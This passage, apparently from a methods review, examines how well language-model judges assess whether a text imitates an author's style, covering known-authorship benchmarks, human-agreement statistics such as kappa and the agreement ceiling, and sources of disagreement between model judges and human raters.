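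The imitation systems' win rates also apply only to these authors. Writers whom GPT-4o recognises easily may have conspicuous habits that another language model could copy easily. Or the judge may score imitations of them more strictly because it detects every departure from those habits. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities, and either could change how the systems compare. Drawing authors at random and reporting the judge's accuracy for each author next to the win rate would have avoided the problem, but the results would have been noisier.

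The judge preferred the author's text to that of other human writers about 97% of the time. But when it compared the selected authors' own texts with imitations by Claude 3 Sonnet with TICL, it preferred the imitation in 54.5% of comparisons for student writing and 57.0% for news. Cho and colleagues treat a win rate of 50% or more for the imitations as a sign that the judge can't tell them from the author's own text.

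An imitation can do this well without matching the author's style perfectly. An author's style varies from text to text, while an imitator works directly from the samples, so an imitation may resemble the samples more than the author's next essay does. TICL also had some advantages. Its writing prompt lists the same eight elements of style as the judge's prompt, and the researchers used a model judge to choose the best version of each author's prompt. They also suspected that Claude had seen some of the news articles in training. High accuracy at telling an author's writing from other people's is therefore a minimum requirement for a judge, and it doesn't show how well the judge can detect a flawed imitation.

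The same caution applies to any result near 50%. Arefin and Hammad (2026), in *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs*, had Claude Sonnet 4 paraphrase tweets in the style of 250 Twitter users. Two model judges, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred the paraphrase to the human original 49.7% of the time on average, which Arefin and Hammad interpret as near-parity. Judges who guessed would produce the same figure. However, these judges' preference for the paraphrases fell to 13.0% when Claude worked from profiles stripped of slang and personal details, so they were not simply guessing and could evidently detect a crude loss of style. A known-authorship test on tweets is needed to show whether they could detect a subtle loss in such short texts.

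### From different genres to two AI drafts

Jangra and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, tested a wider range of writing: Amazon food reviews, scientific abstracts, blogs, emails from the company Enron, song lyrics, Reddit posts, Reuters news and short stories. In the revised version of their paper, the benchmark has 636 instances. Each instance has a reference text and two candidates, in three settings:

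- **Different domains.** One candidate is by the author of the reference text and belongs to the same kind of writing. The other is by a different author and of a different kind, such as a song lyric against an email. The researchers included this mainly as a sanity check.
- **Different authors in one domain.** Both candidates are the same kind of writing, but only one is by the author.
- **Personalised and generic AI text.** GPT-4o first reconstructed a request that could have produced the author's genuine text. It then answered the request twice, once with another text by the author as a sample of style and once without. The judge had to pick the answer written with the sample.

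| Method | Different domains | Different authors | Personalised or generic AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 75.0% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 67.9% | 60.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9% | 60.8% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 26.3% | 41.8% |
| StyleDistance embedding | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |

BLEU, an old measure that needs very little compute, counts the word sequences a candidate shares with the reference text. GPT-4.1 was clearly the best judge in the two settings with human candidates, but its lead over BLEU on the AI texts could have been due to chance.

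GPT-4.1's 80.7% accuracy between authors is close to GPT-4o's 78.1% with one reference text in the test by Cho and colleagues. The two tests used different models and texts, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, both results suggest that a good model of that period made about one mistake in five when it had a single sample.

The AI texts are the hardest to tell apart because one model wrote both in answer to the same request, so they share that model's habits and cover similar content. In the embedding of Wegmann and colleagues, the right candidate was more similar to the reference text than the wrong one was, by an average of 0.69 between domains, 0.19 between authors and 0.05 between the AI texts.

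This setting is also the closest to what people want a model judge to do. A developer who has changed a writing assistant wants to know which of two AI drafts answering the same request sounds more like the user. That comparison could easily be harder than the one in the benchmark, because the AI will normally have had access to the user's writing for both drafts.

The 67.8% measures accuracy only if the draft written with the sample is always closer to the author's style. Jangra and colleagues presume that it is, but acknowledge that it may not be. They inspected the drafts and found that GPT-4o often failed to pick up features such as ellipses, unusual capitalisation and niche slang. If the sample made no difference to the style of some drafts, those pairs have no right answer, and a perfect judge would pick the draft with the sample only half the time. A perfect judge would score 67.8%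 overall if the sample had brought the draft closer in about 36% of pairs and made no difference in the rest.

The human part of the study suggests that many pairs really were that close. Three people compared the style of personalised and generic drafts in 396 cases, and could also answer that the drafts were alike or that neither fitted. They picked one draft in only 91, 35 and 43 cases. The 67.8% therefore reflects both the judge's mistakes and the writing model's failures, and the benchmark cannot separate the two.

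Results also depended on the kind of writing. On Reddit posts, where the author's text averaged 38 words, even the researchers' best combination of methods chose the personalised draft 53.6% of the time. Enron emails were also difficult, because they are short and the employees wrote in a similar corporate style about overlapping subjects. Longer reference texts might improve accuracy on emails.

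### Why small models scored below half

Llama-3.1-8B scored 15.7% on the easiest comparisons, where guessing between the two candidates should be right 50% of the time. It scored this low without systematically favoring the wrong text, because the prompt allowed four answers, "A", "B", "Both" and "None", and the researchers counted the last two as wrong. Guessing evenly among the four would be right 25% of the time. The smallest models answered "Both" or "None" more often than larger ones did, so their scores partly measure how often they did not pick one text.

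To see how the extra options had affected accuracy, Jangra and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a version of the prompt that accepted only "A" or "B". Its average accuracy across the three settings rose from 37.9% to 51.0%, a gain of 13 percentage points, which they report as a 34.5% improvement relative to the starting figure. Guessing would achieve about the same accuracy, so the forced choice removed the penalty for not choosing but gave no evidence that the model could recognise style.

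(The main results put the same model at an average of 27.9% with the original prompt. The prompt experiment set aside 64 of the 636 instances, but that can't explain the difference, because the model got more answers right on the smaller set than on the full one. The prompts are best compared only with each other.)

The researchers then tried automatic prompt optimisation, in which a program repeatedly has a language model criticise a prompt's mistakes and rewrite it. This raised the original prompt's accuracy from 37.9% to 47.2%. A version that asked for the answer in a fixed computer-readable format rose from 28.8% to 47.1%, and the forced-choice version stayed at about 51%. All of these scores are at or below the level of guessing, so wording can change a weak judge's score a lot without making the judge useful.

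For larger models, extra answers such as "Both" have some value, because "Both" may be the most accurate answer when two drafts are nearly identical. Researchers can keep that information by allowing ties and reporting how often they occur, or they can force a choice and accept that some verdicts will be arbitrary. Counting ties as errors, as happened with the ratings in the experiment by Cho and colleagues, treats indecision as bad judgement.

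### Combining several measures

Jangra and colleagues also let several methods vote. The idea is that methods which make different mistakes can outvote one another's errors. If three methods are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, a majority of them is right with probability

3p² − 2p³

With *p* at 0.70, this comes to 0.784. In practice, similar methods make similar mistakes. BLEU alone reached 70.0% between authors, and a vote among BLEU and two related measures of shared wording, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, reached 70.4%.

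Combining different kinds of methods improved accuracy. ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and StyleDistance had the same average accuracy, 72.2%, but they disagreed on 35% of pairs when comparing authors. A weighted vote of BLEU, ROUGE-2 and two style embeddings averaged 78.0% across the three settings, almost 5 points above BLEU, the most accurate of the four. On the AI drafts, a simple majority vote of five such measures, none of which used a language model as a judge, reached 68.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1's 67.8%.

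Part of that success may come from copied phrases. The researchers suggest GPT-4o may have seen the original texts in training. It could also have borrowed expressions from the style sample that the author repeats elsewhere. Either would raise the BLEU score without bringing the style much closer in other respects.

Adding weaker methods to a strong judge did little to improve accuracy. The best combination, of GPT-4.1, StyleDistance, BLEU and ROUGE-1, averaged 82.1%, against 81.5% for GPT-4.1 alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A majority vote of GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Qwen3-32B did worse than GPT-4.1 alone, averaging 78.6%. The figures for combinations are also optimistic, because the researchers report the best combinations they found and set the voting weights from accuracy on the test itself. They present the weighted votes as an upper limit, not a method ready for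 use. Measures that need little computation can still be worth combining when no strong judge is available, or as a check on one.

### Judging a text without a rival

Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts share an author. It is harder than choosing the closer of two candidates because the judge also needs a cut-off for how much variation to allow within one person's writing.

Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?*, tried this with GPT-4 Turbo and other models of the time. The models tended to answer "different" unless the test had equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. In one example, GPT-4 was given two film reviews by the same person and concluded that different people had written them, because one was about a teen comedy and the other about a horror film. Telling it to disregard topic didn't change the answer.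 It answered correctly only when the prompt also listed features to examine, such as modal verbs, punctuation, humour and spelling mistakes.

The list also helped on a related task, picking the author of a blog post from ten candidates, where guessing would be right 10% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 37% to 87% with the list, but the test had only about 30 posts, and later results are lower. *EDITORS Know Your Style!* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompting method on larger benchmarks, also with ten authors. GPT-4 was right on 68% of blog posts, while two newer but small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3.5-27B, were right on 35% and 38%. On news, all three were right about 57% of the time.

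Training a model on the authors in question works far better. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on texts by the ten authors while suppressing the parts of its internal activity most associated with content. The resulting model was right 96% of the time on both benchmarks. Without this training, Llama-3.1-8B did no better than chance as a judge in the experiments by Jangra and colleagues, which suggests that lack of training was a larger obstacle than the model's small size. However, the model needs labelled examples of each author's writing, and a new user of an email assistant may not have many.

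Verification avoids this, because a model can learn from some authors and then judge others. In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-4-31B on German texts from a fan-fiction website and tested it on authors it had not seen. To limit clues from topic, they drew each same-author pair from two different stories, reviews of two different stories, or two different forum threads. The best versions had F1 scores of 0.89 on reviews, 0.80 on stories and 0.78 on forum posts. F1 accounts for both false matches and missed ones, and guessing would score about 0.5 on this balanced test.

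Their results also depended on the choice of texts. A model trained on stories or forum posts scored about 0.2 lower when tested on reviews. Scores also fell by as much as 0.21 as the time between the two texts increased, up to ten years. If a model judge compares a new email written in someone's style with that person's old essays, a low score may therefore reflect the difference in genre or the passage of time rather than a poor imitation.

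In *AuthBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the type of model that was best at finding an author's other texts in a collection was not the best at verification, and the top scores were far from perfect. Researchers should therefore test a judge on the task they need it for, as Baumler and colleagues did when they chose LUAR.

### Models that recognise the author

Models have improved a great deal since Cho and Jangra's tests. *Better Call Claude*, a study of four language models, reports that they can detect a change of author from one sentence to the next without special training. It also finds signs that the latest of these models are more sensitive to style, independent of content, than earlier work had suggested.

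The strongest evidence comes from *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (November 2026). Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave leading models a single text and asked who wrote it, without providing reference texts, a list of candidates or web access. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, and gave the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. On the simpler question of whether a person or an AI wrote a text's prose, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time and Fable 5.2 94%.

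These abilities suggest that a current model would do better than GPT-4o on the two-candidate test, though naming an author from memory is a different task from comparing a candidate with samples. They also create a new problem for known-authorship tests, because a judge that already recognizes an author's style can pick the right candidate without using the reference texts. Its accuracy will then be higher than it would be for people whose writing it has never encountered.

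Desai and colleagues found that accuracy depended heavily on how familiar the model was with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as well known to it, 20% of those by authors it rated as moderately familiar, and none of 91 stories by unknown authors. Using recent texts doesn't solve the problem. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of each of the 15 stories it saw by very popular authors, although the stories had appeared after its training ended. It could not have memorised them, but it had plenty of the writers' earlier work to learn from.

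Before running a comparison, a researcher can check whether the judge already knows an author's writing by showing it each genuine text alone and asking who wrote it. If it names the author, the known-authorship test partly measures memory. A quicker check is to ask the model how familiar it is with the author's name. Desai and colleagues found that the answer predicted whether the model could identify that person's writing. Tests meant for an email assistant should use people who have published little or nothing online, because the judge will know most users' writing only from the reference texts.

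## Measuring agreement between model judges and human raters

Unlike a known-authorship test, a comparison of two imitations has no answer key, so researchers usually check a model judge's verdicts against those of human raters. They often summarise the result in one figure, such as "80% agreement with humans". That figure means little unless the reader knows how the researchers handled ties, whether they compared the judge with individual raters or with a consensus, and whether they compared verdicts on single texts or scores for whole systems.

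### Ties

The widely quoted figure of about 80% agreement between model judges and human raters comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which introduced MT-Bench, a set of questions for comparing chatbots. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) point out that the study removed ties and inconsistent verdicts. When these were included, agreement between model judges and crowdsourced raters was about 60%. The raters judged the quality of answers, not their style, but ties affect agreement in the same way in any pairwise comparison.

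An invented example shows how one set of verdicts can produce both figures. A model judge and a human rater each compare 100 pairs of imitations. Both pick a winner on 70 pairs, and they pick the same one 56 times. On 26 pairs, one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Both call a tie on the last four.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every pair with a tie | 56 / 70 | 80% |
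| Give half credit when only one of them calls a tie | (56 + 4 + 13) / 100 | 73% |
| Treat a tie as a third answer | (56 + 4) / 100 | 60% |

Two judges guessing evenly among three possible answers would agree on only a third of the pairs, so Wu and Aji are too harsh in describing 60% as slightly better than random guessing. But the lower chance level doesn't fully account for the fall in agreement. If the judge and the rater in the example each call 17 ties and otherwise choose A and B equally often, kappa drops from 0.60 without the ties to 0.36 with them.

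Dropping ties also removes the closest pairs, which matter most when two systems imitate an author almost equally well. An 80% agreement figure without ties measures only how often two judges pick the same text when both see a difference. Researchers who report it should also say how many pairs they left out.

In their own experiment, Wu and Aji kept the ties. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, including a correct one, a very short one, one with factual errors, and one with a language learner's grammar mistakes. Crowd workers, GPT-4 and Claude-1 compared the answers in pairs, and 20 experts compared a sample of 200 pairs. Kappa was 0.11 between GPT-4 and the crowd workers, 0.09 between GPT-4 and the experts, and no higher between the two human groups (0.08). People called ties more often than the models did, which limits how often people and models could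 agree.

The kappa between GPT-4 and Claude-1 was 0.51. Agreement between two model judges is therefore weak evidence that either agrees with human raters.

### The agreement ceiling

A judge that is always right will still disagree with raters when they make mistakes. The less reliable the raters are, the more often this happens, and their agreement with one another gives an estimate of their reliability.

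Suppose that every pair has one right answer and that each rater finds it with probability *a*, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between two raters = a² + (1 − a)²

If raters choose each candidate half of the time, they agree by chance on half of the pairs. Putting both values into the formula for kappa gives

kappa = (2a − 1)², so a = (1 + √kappa) / 2

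In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, the experts' kappa of 0.58 on prompted AI corresponds to an *a* of about 0.88. The general readers' kappa of 0.10 corresponds to an *a* of about 0.66.

Now add a model judge that is right with probability *m*. It agrees with a single rater when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement between judge and rater = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

If raters do better than chance, this is highest when *m* is 1. It then equals *a*, the *agreement ceiling*.

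| | Experts | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters with each other | 79% | 55% |
| Perfect judge with one rater | 88% | 66% |
| Perfect judge with the majority of three raters | 96% | 73% |

A perfect judge would match a single general reader only 66% of the time. Two general readers match each other even less often, because both make mistakes. A judge can therefore agree with a rater more often than raters agree with each other, although researchers sometimes treat agreement between raters as the upper limit.

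The formula can also be used to estimate a judge's accuracy from its observed agreement with raters. If a judge agrees with individual general readers 60% of the time, it is right on about 82% of pairs. The same agreement with individual experts would mean it is right on only 63%. If a judge appears to agree with individual general readers 80% of the time, something other than accuracy must be raising the figure. The researchers may have dropped ties or used a consensus, or the judge may share the readers' mistakes.

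### When raters differ in taste

The derivation assumes that each pair has a single right answer, that all pairs are equally hard, that everyone's mistakes are independent, and that raters choose the two candidates equally often. Real comparisons of style are unlikely to meet all these conditions.

The ceiling is lower if some pairs are harder to judge than others. In an extreme case, general readers might all agree on 10% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Their kappa would still be 0.10, but the best possible judge would match a reader on only 55% of pairs, because it would match on all of the easy pairs and half of the others. The true ceiling is therefore between 55% and 66% for general readers and between 79% and 88% for experts.

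Differences of taste are a more basic problem. Suppose that 66% of readers judge style by rhythm and 34% by vocabulary, that each reader applies their own standard without error, and that the two standards always favour opposite candidates. Two readers picked at random again agree on 55% of pairs, and kappa is again 0.10. A judge that matches 66% of readers applies the majority's standard, so it makes no sense to call it "perfect". A judge given each reader's standard could match all of them, so 66% would no longer be a ceiling.

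Kappa doesn't show which of these situations applies. If repeated pairs show that the differences are stable, researchers can report the judge's agreement with each group of readers separately.

A model judge that makes the same errors as the human raters can reach or even exceed the agreement ceiling without being accurate.

### Ratings on a scale

With pointwise ratings, two judges can rank texts the same way but rarely give the same score. Researchers therefore often report a correlation, which is 1 when the scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls as the other rises. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses their ranks. Neither reflects a constant difference between judges. If a model always scores texts one point higher than the human rater does, their correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score.

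*Krippendorff's alpha* does take such differences into account:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Like kappa, alpha is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers can weight disagreements by their size. If they use squared differences, for instance, scores of 3 and 4 count as a disagreement of 1, and scores of 1 and 4 as a disagreement of 9. Alpha also allows for more than two raters and for missing ratings, which is useful when each rater sees only some of the texts.

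### One rater or a consensus

Averaging several people's ratings cancels out some of their errors, so a judge usually agrees more closely with the average than with one person. Comparing the judge's agreement with the average to one person's agreement with another therefore overstates how well the judge does relative to a human rater.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's agreement with human raters to the raters' agreement with each other. GPT-5 scored things that people had made with a chatbot: copies of a target image, messages applying for a sales job, and funny phrases built from a set of initials. Three people also rated 54 submissions for each task. The average correlation across the tasks was 0.298 between two raters and 0.301 between GPT-5 and the raters' average. Morabito and colleagues concluded that the judge agreed with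 people about as well as people agreed with each other, and they called human agreement the practical ceiling.

A fairer test asks how well a fourth person would have agreed with the same average. If any two raters have a correlation of *r*, another rater of the same kind should have a correlation with the average of *k* raters of about

r × √[k / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

| Task | Two raters | GPT-5 and average of three | Fourth rater and average of three (estimate) |
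|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Job message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Funny phrases | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

By this standard, GPT-5 did at least as well as another person on the images but worse on both writing tasks. The estimates are rough because there were only 54 submissions and the formula is only approximate for Spearman's correlation, which Morabito and colleagues used. Still, the apparent equality came from combining two different comparisons. On the images, the judge's correlation with the average human rating was well above the correlation between two raters, which again shows that agreement between raters doesn't limit how well a judge can match their average.

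Two recent studies of fiction measured agreement on style specifically, and both compared the model judge with combined human ratings. *GENIE* (2026) measures how novel a story is in plot, setting, style and other features. It generates questions about each feature, extracts each story's answers, and has a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, rate how similar two stories' answers are on a four-point scale. To validate the model's ratings, the researchers hired four annotators and had two of them rate each of 3,000 pairs of answers. For the style questions, agreement (alpha) was 0.53 between annotators and 0.57 between the model and the annotators' average.

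If alpha is treated as a correlation, another annotator would have correlated with that average at about 0.61. The model was therefore roughly as good as one more annotator, although the raw figures might suggest it was clearly better. The annotators also compared short descriptions of style instead of the prose itself, so the result is little evidence of whether the model can recognise an author's style.

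Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, used a model judge to label stories as mainly descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy, and checked 100 of them by hand. Human annotators agreed with each other on 89.3% of style labels, while the judge agreed with their combined label on 91.7%. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos suggest that combining the labels helped the judge by removing individual annotators' quirks, but the difference amounts to two or three stories, so it could also be due to chance. High agreement on these labels doesn't imply high agreement on stylistic similarity, because a reader can see that a story is full of dialogue without knowing anything about its author.

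### What studies of style transfer add

*Style transfer* means rewriting a text to change a general property such as politeness or sentiment while keeping its content. Researchers in this field run *meta-evaluations*, which test automatic measures against human ratings. The results are only indirect evidence about resemblance to an author.

*Text Style Transfer Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of model judges with human raters. It used 732 sentences from Yelp reviews that three older systems had rewritten to turn praise into complaint or the reverse. Each model judge scored the change of style using 11 differently worded prompts, and these scores were averaged. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, had a Spearman correlation of 0.574 with the human ratings. A small classifier trained for the purpose reached 0.497, and Llama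 2 70B only 0.178. The smallest models had correlations close to zero or slightly negative.

GPT-4 later did much better. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha et al., 2025) tested it on changes of sentiment in English, Hindi and Bengali, and on the removal of toxic language in English and Hindi. Its Pearson correlations with human ratings of style ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, while those of Llama-3.1 8B ranged from −0.17 to 0.20. Llama's correlations rose to between 0.24 and 0.50 when it gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of ratings, so part of its difficulty was in using the rating scale.

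The high figures for GPT-4 don't carry over to imitation. Changing "it was horrible" to "it was great" clearly reverses the sentiment, whereas two imitations of one author may differ only in small habits.

Agreement also varies with the texts. In *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) used Llama 3 70B to rate the strength of style changes in six datasets. The correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings ranged from 0.25, on arguments rewritten to be more appropriate, to 0.63, on a test set the researchers built themselves.

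Their test set was mainly for checking measures of content. For each sentence, one rewrite changed the wording a great deal but kept the meaning, while another stayed close to the original wording but introduced an error. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, had an average correlation of 0.57 with human ratings of content on the output of existing systems, but its correlation on the new test set was −0.17. Llama 3 70B's correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.82.

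Pauli and colleagues suspect that counting shared words looked like a good way to measure meaning because existing systems' successful rewrites happened to stay close to the original. A judge of stylistic similarity could look accurate for a similar reason. If the best imitations in a test also copy the most phrases, a judge that only looks for copied phrases will agree with human raters, but it will fail once a system imitates an author well without copying. A test should therefore include good imitations with few copied phrases and poor ones with many.

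### Single texts and whole systems

Researchers can compare a model judge's scores with human ratings on each text, or average the scores for each system first and compare the averages. The second method usually gives higher agreement because random errors on individual texts partly cancel out.

A study of a different task shows how large the difference can be. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and a panel of three model judges rated 300 answers from 25 language models, about 12 from each, on five traits, including caution and boldness.

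| Trait | Correlation per answer | Correlation per language model |
|---|---|---|
| Guardedness (caution, refusals) | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Deference (staying within the request) | 0.14 | 0.38 |

The panel's deference scores predicted people's ratings of individual answers very poorly, and their ratings of a language model overall somewhat better. Contreras chose the 300 answers to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which makes agreement look higher than it would in an ordinary sample.

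Averaging a judge's ratings over 12 texts cuts random errors by a factor of about 3.5, since they shrink with the square root of the number of texts, but it doesn't reduce systematic errors. When verbosity ratings were averaged for each language model, the panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with answer length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Collecting more answers would only have made the estimate of that difference more precise.

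Averages of human ratings are also noisy. Contreras repeatedly split each language model's human ratings in half at random and estimated the reliability of the averages at between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the trait. Even a perfect measure can correlate with such averages only at about the square root of their reliability, here 0.56 to 0.79. As with the agreement ceiling, the square root arises because a perfect measure adds no errors of its own to those of the raters.

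Agreement on how systems rank is easy to overrate when there are few systems. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts and general readers ranked three prompted models in the same order, but two random rankings of three systems match one time in six. When Pauli and colleagues checked whether measures of content ranked systems as people did, they found significant correlations on only three datasets, probably because the others included too few systems.

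Whether to measure agreement on systems or on individual texts depends on how the judge will be used. A developer choosing between two writing assistants needs a judge that agrees with people about systems, but an assistant that writes several drafts and sends the user the one closest to the target style needs a judge that is right about individual texts. A high correlation between systems is no evidence that a judge is right about individual texts.

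### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures says whether a model judge is good enough to replace a human rater. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a rule for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compares the model with each rater in turn, using the other raters as the standard for both. For pairwise comparisons of style, it works like this:

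1. At least three people and the model judge the same set of pairs.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each pair, the researcher counts how many of the remaining raters made the same choice as that person, and how many made the same choice as the model.
3. The model earns a point if its count is at least as high as the person's. The person earns a point if their count is at least as high as the model's. If the counts are equal, both earn a point.
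4. The researcher works out the share of pairs on which each earned a point. The model passes against this person if a statistical test shows that its share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that the model is cheaper and faster. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the model would replace experts and 0.1 when it would replace crowd workers.
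5. The researcher repeats steps 2 to 4 for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. If the model passes against at least half of the raters, it may replace them.

For ratings on a scale, the researcher compares how far the person's score and the model's score are from the other raters' scores, instead of counting matching choices.

The rule avoids the unequal comparison made by Morabito and colleagues, because the model and the person face the same remaining raters. It can still be too lenient when raters hardly agree. Under the simple assumptions used for the agreement ceiling, with three raters, the person's share exceeds the model's by an average of

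(2a − 1)(a − m)

The shares differ only because of pairs where the person and the model disagree and the other two raters agree with each other. Those two raters are both right more often than they are both wrong, by 2a − 1, and the person is right more often than the model, by a − m.

Suppose a coin toss replaces the model, so that *m* is 0.5. Against three general readers with a kappa of 0.10, the average gap is 0.05. That is within the allowance of 0.1, so the coin would usually pass with about a thousand pairs. Against three experts with a kappa of 0.58, the gap is 0.29, and the coin fails even with the allowance of 0.2.

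Using more raters helps because the majority of a larger group is more often right. With 20 general readers per pair, the coin's gap grows to about 0.13 and the coin fails the test. Researchers can check for this problem by running random choices through the same test. If random choices also pass, the raters agree too little for the test to show that the model judge is any good.

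## Why model judges and human raters reach different verdicts on style

Agreement figures show how often a model judge and human raters differ, but they don't explain the difference. An invented pair shows how two careful judges could disagree. The reference text is a message from someone with a broken boiler:

- "The boiler man came. He stayed an hour, ate two biscuits and said it was the valve. It was not the valve."

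Two systems then write a message in this person's style about a delayed train:

- **Candidate A:** "The train stopped. It stayed an hour outside Crewe and the guard said it was the signals. It was very annoying."
- **Candidate B:** "We sat outside Crewe for so long that the guard, having apologised for the signals, came back to apologise for the apology."

A model judge with a prompt about sentence structure, punctuation and diction would plausibly choose A, because it has three short sentences, like the reference text, and reuses "stayed an hour" and "said it was the". A reader would plausibly choose B for its deadpan humour, because A ends by stating a feeling that the writer of the boiler message left unsaid.

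Five causes could explain why model judges and human raters disagree about style. They may be answering different questions, or weighing different features. A shared topic or a copied phrase may raise one candidate's score. Either judge may mistake good writing for close imitation, and a model judge may favour the habits of AI prose. Each cause needs its own test, because fixing one may not fix the others.

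### Different questions

The question "Which of these did this person write?" can have a different answer from "Which of these sounds more like this person?" Any clue can help identify the author, including habits that few readers notice, whereas resemblance depends on the impression a text makes.

A prompt can blur the distinction between matching an author's style and identifying human writing. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) gave GPT-4o a passage and two continuations, one by the original author and one by a language model imitating the author's style. The prompt asked for the author's own continuation but also described the task as identifying human writing. The same continuation was the right answer to both questions, so a judge could do well by spotting AI prose without recognising the author's style. Its accuracy would then not show how it compares two AI imitations.

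Rewriting can also make a text sound less like AI without making it sound much more like its author. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) trained small language models to rewrite AI-edited paragraphs in the style of one scientist. Five model judges rated how AI-written each paragraph seemed, from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely AI). The scientist's original paragraphs averaged 3.47, the AI-edited versions 6.85 and the rewrites 5.34, so the rewriting closed almost half of the gap.

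The rewrites did less well on measures of personal style. A classifier trained to tell the scientist's paragraphs from AI-edited ones gave the rewrites a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the scientist's. The rewrites also came hardly any closer to the scientist's profile of sentence length, punctuation and similar features, though this is weak evidence because paragraph length dominated the profile and the rewriting barely changed it. Testing only whether the rewrites sounded human would have shown a clear success.

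Researchers can test for this cause by asking models and human raters both questions about the same pairs of texts. If the two agree more often when they answer the same question, the wording explains part of the gap. Researchers can also pair an AI imitation of the target author with a text written by another person. Judges will tend to choose the human text if they are looking for human writing, but should choose a good imitation if they are looking for resemblance to the target author.

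### Different features

Even with identical instructions, a model and a reader may notice different things. In the ratings of chatbot answers that Contreras collected, agreement between people and model judges seemed to depend on the trait. The intraclass correlation, which falls when judges rank answers differently or use different parts of the scale, was 0.45 for verbosity but 0.16 for boldness and 0.12 for deference. Verbosity is visible on the page, whereas boldness and deference require more interpretation. Guardedness was an exception, since it also takes some interpretation but had the highest agreement (0.51).

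People and models also make different choices when they write for the same readers. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had people and GPT-4o revise AI-written summaries of Wikipedia articles to suit children. GPT-4o's versions averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for people's. GPT-4o's versions also had a less varied vocabulary and were easier to read according to the Flesch formula, which gives higher scores to text with short words and sentences. Among the summaries that people changed most, GPT-4o's drafts had lacked the informal style that people thought right for children.

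This evidence is indirect because Gröner and Chiou studied revising, not judging. Some participants just deleted sentences, which accounts for part of the difference in length, and shorter texts have a more varied vocabulary anyway. The researchers also kept only 30 of the 64 people who finished the task, excluding those who rushed or left the first summary unchanged.

Software can respond to features that readers would not consider. Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs to tell whether a human or one of six language models had written a product review. It was right 87% of the time. Its 20 most useful features include each of "don't", "it's" and "I've" twice, probably because some reviews had straight apostrophes and others had curly ones. A language model receives the two characters as different input, so a model judge could also respond to the difference.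 Researchers can prevent this by converting all apostrophes and quotation marks to one form before the model judges the texts.

A more general test is to edit one feature at a time and see whose verdict changes. In the train example, a researcher could join candidate A's three sentences into one, or replace candidate B's joke with a plain complaint. If the first edit changes the model's choice and the second changes the readers', their verdicts depend on different features.

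It is hard to change one aspect of style without changing others. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, asked a language model to rewrite texts so that only one aspect of style changed, then had GPT-4.1 rate the changes in six aspects. GPT-4.1 rated vocabulary as the most changed aspect in 98.5% of the rewrites meant to change vocabulary, but rated structure as the most changed in only 25.5% of those meant to change structure. A researcher who tests a judge's sensitivity to structure or humour should therefore check each edit by hand.

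### Shared topics and copied phrases

A judge may rate a candidate text highly for its content or for repeating the author's words. Tests on texts of known authorship showed that GPT-4o relied partly on topic, despite an instruction to ignore it. A judge's explanations can mislead researchers who use them to check for such influences.

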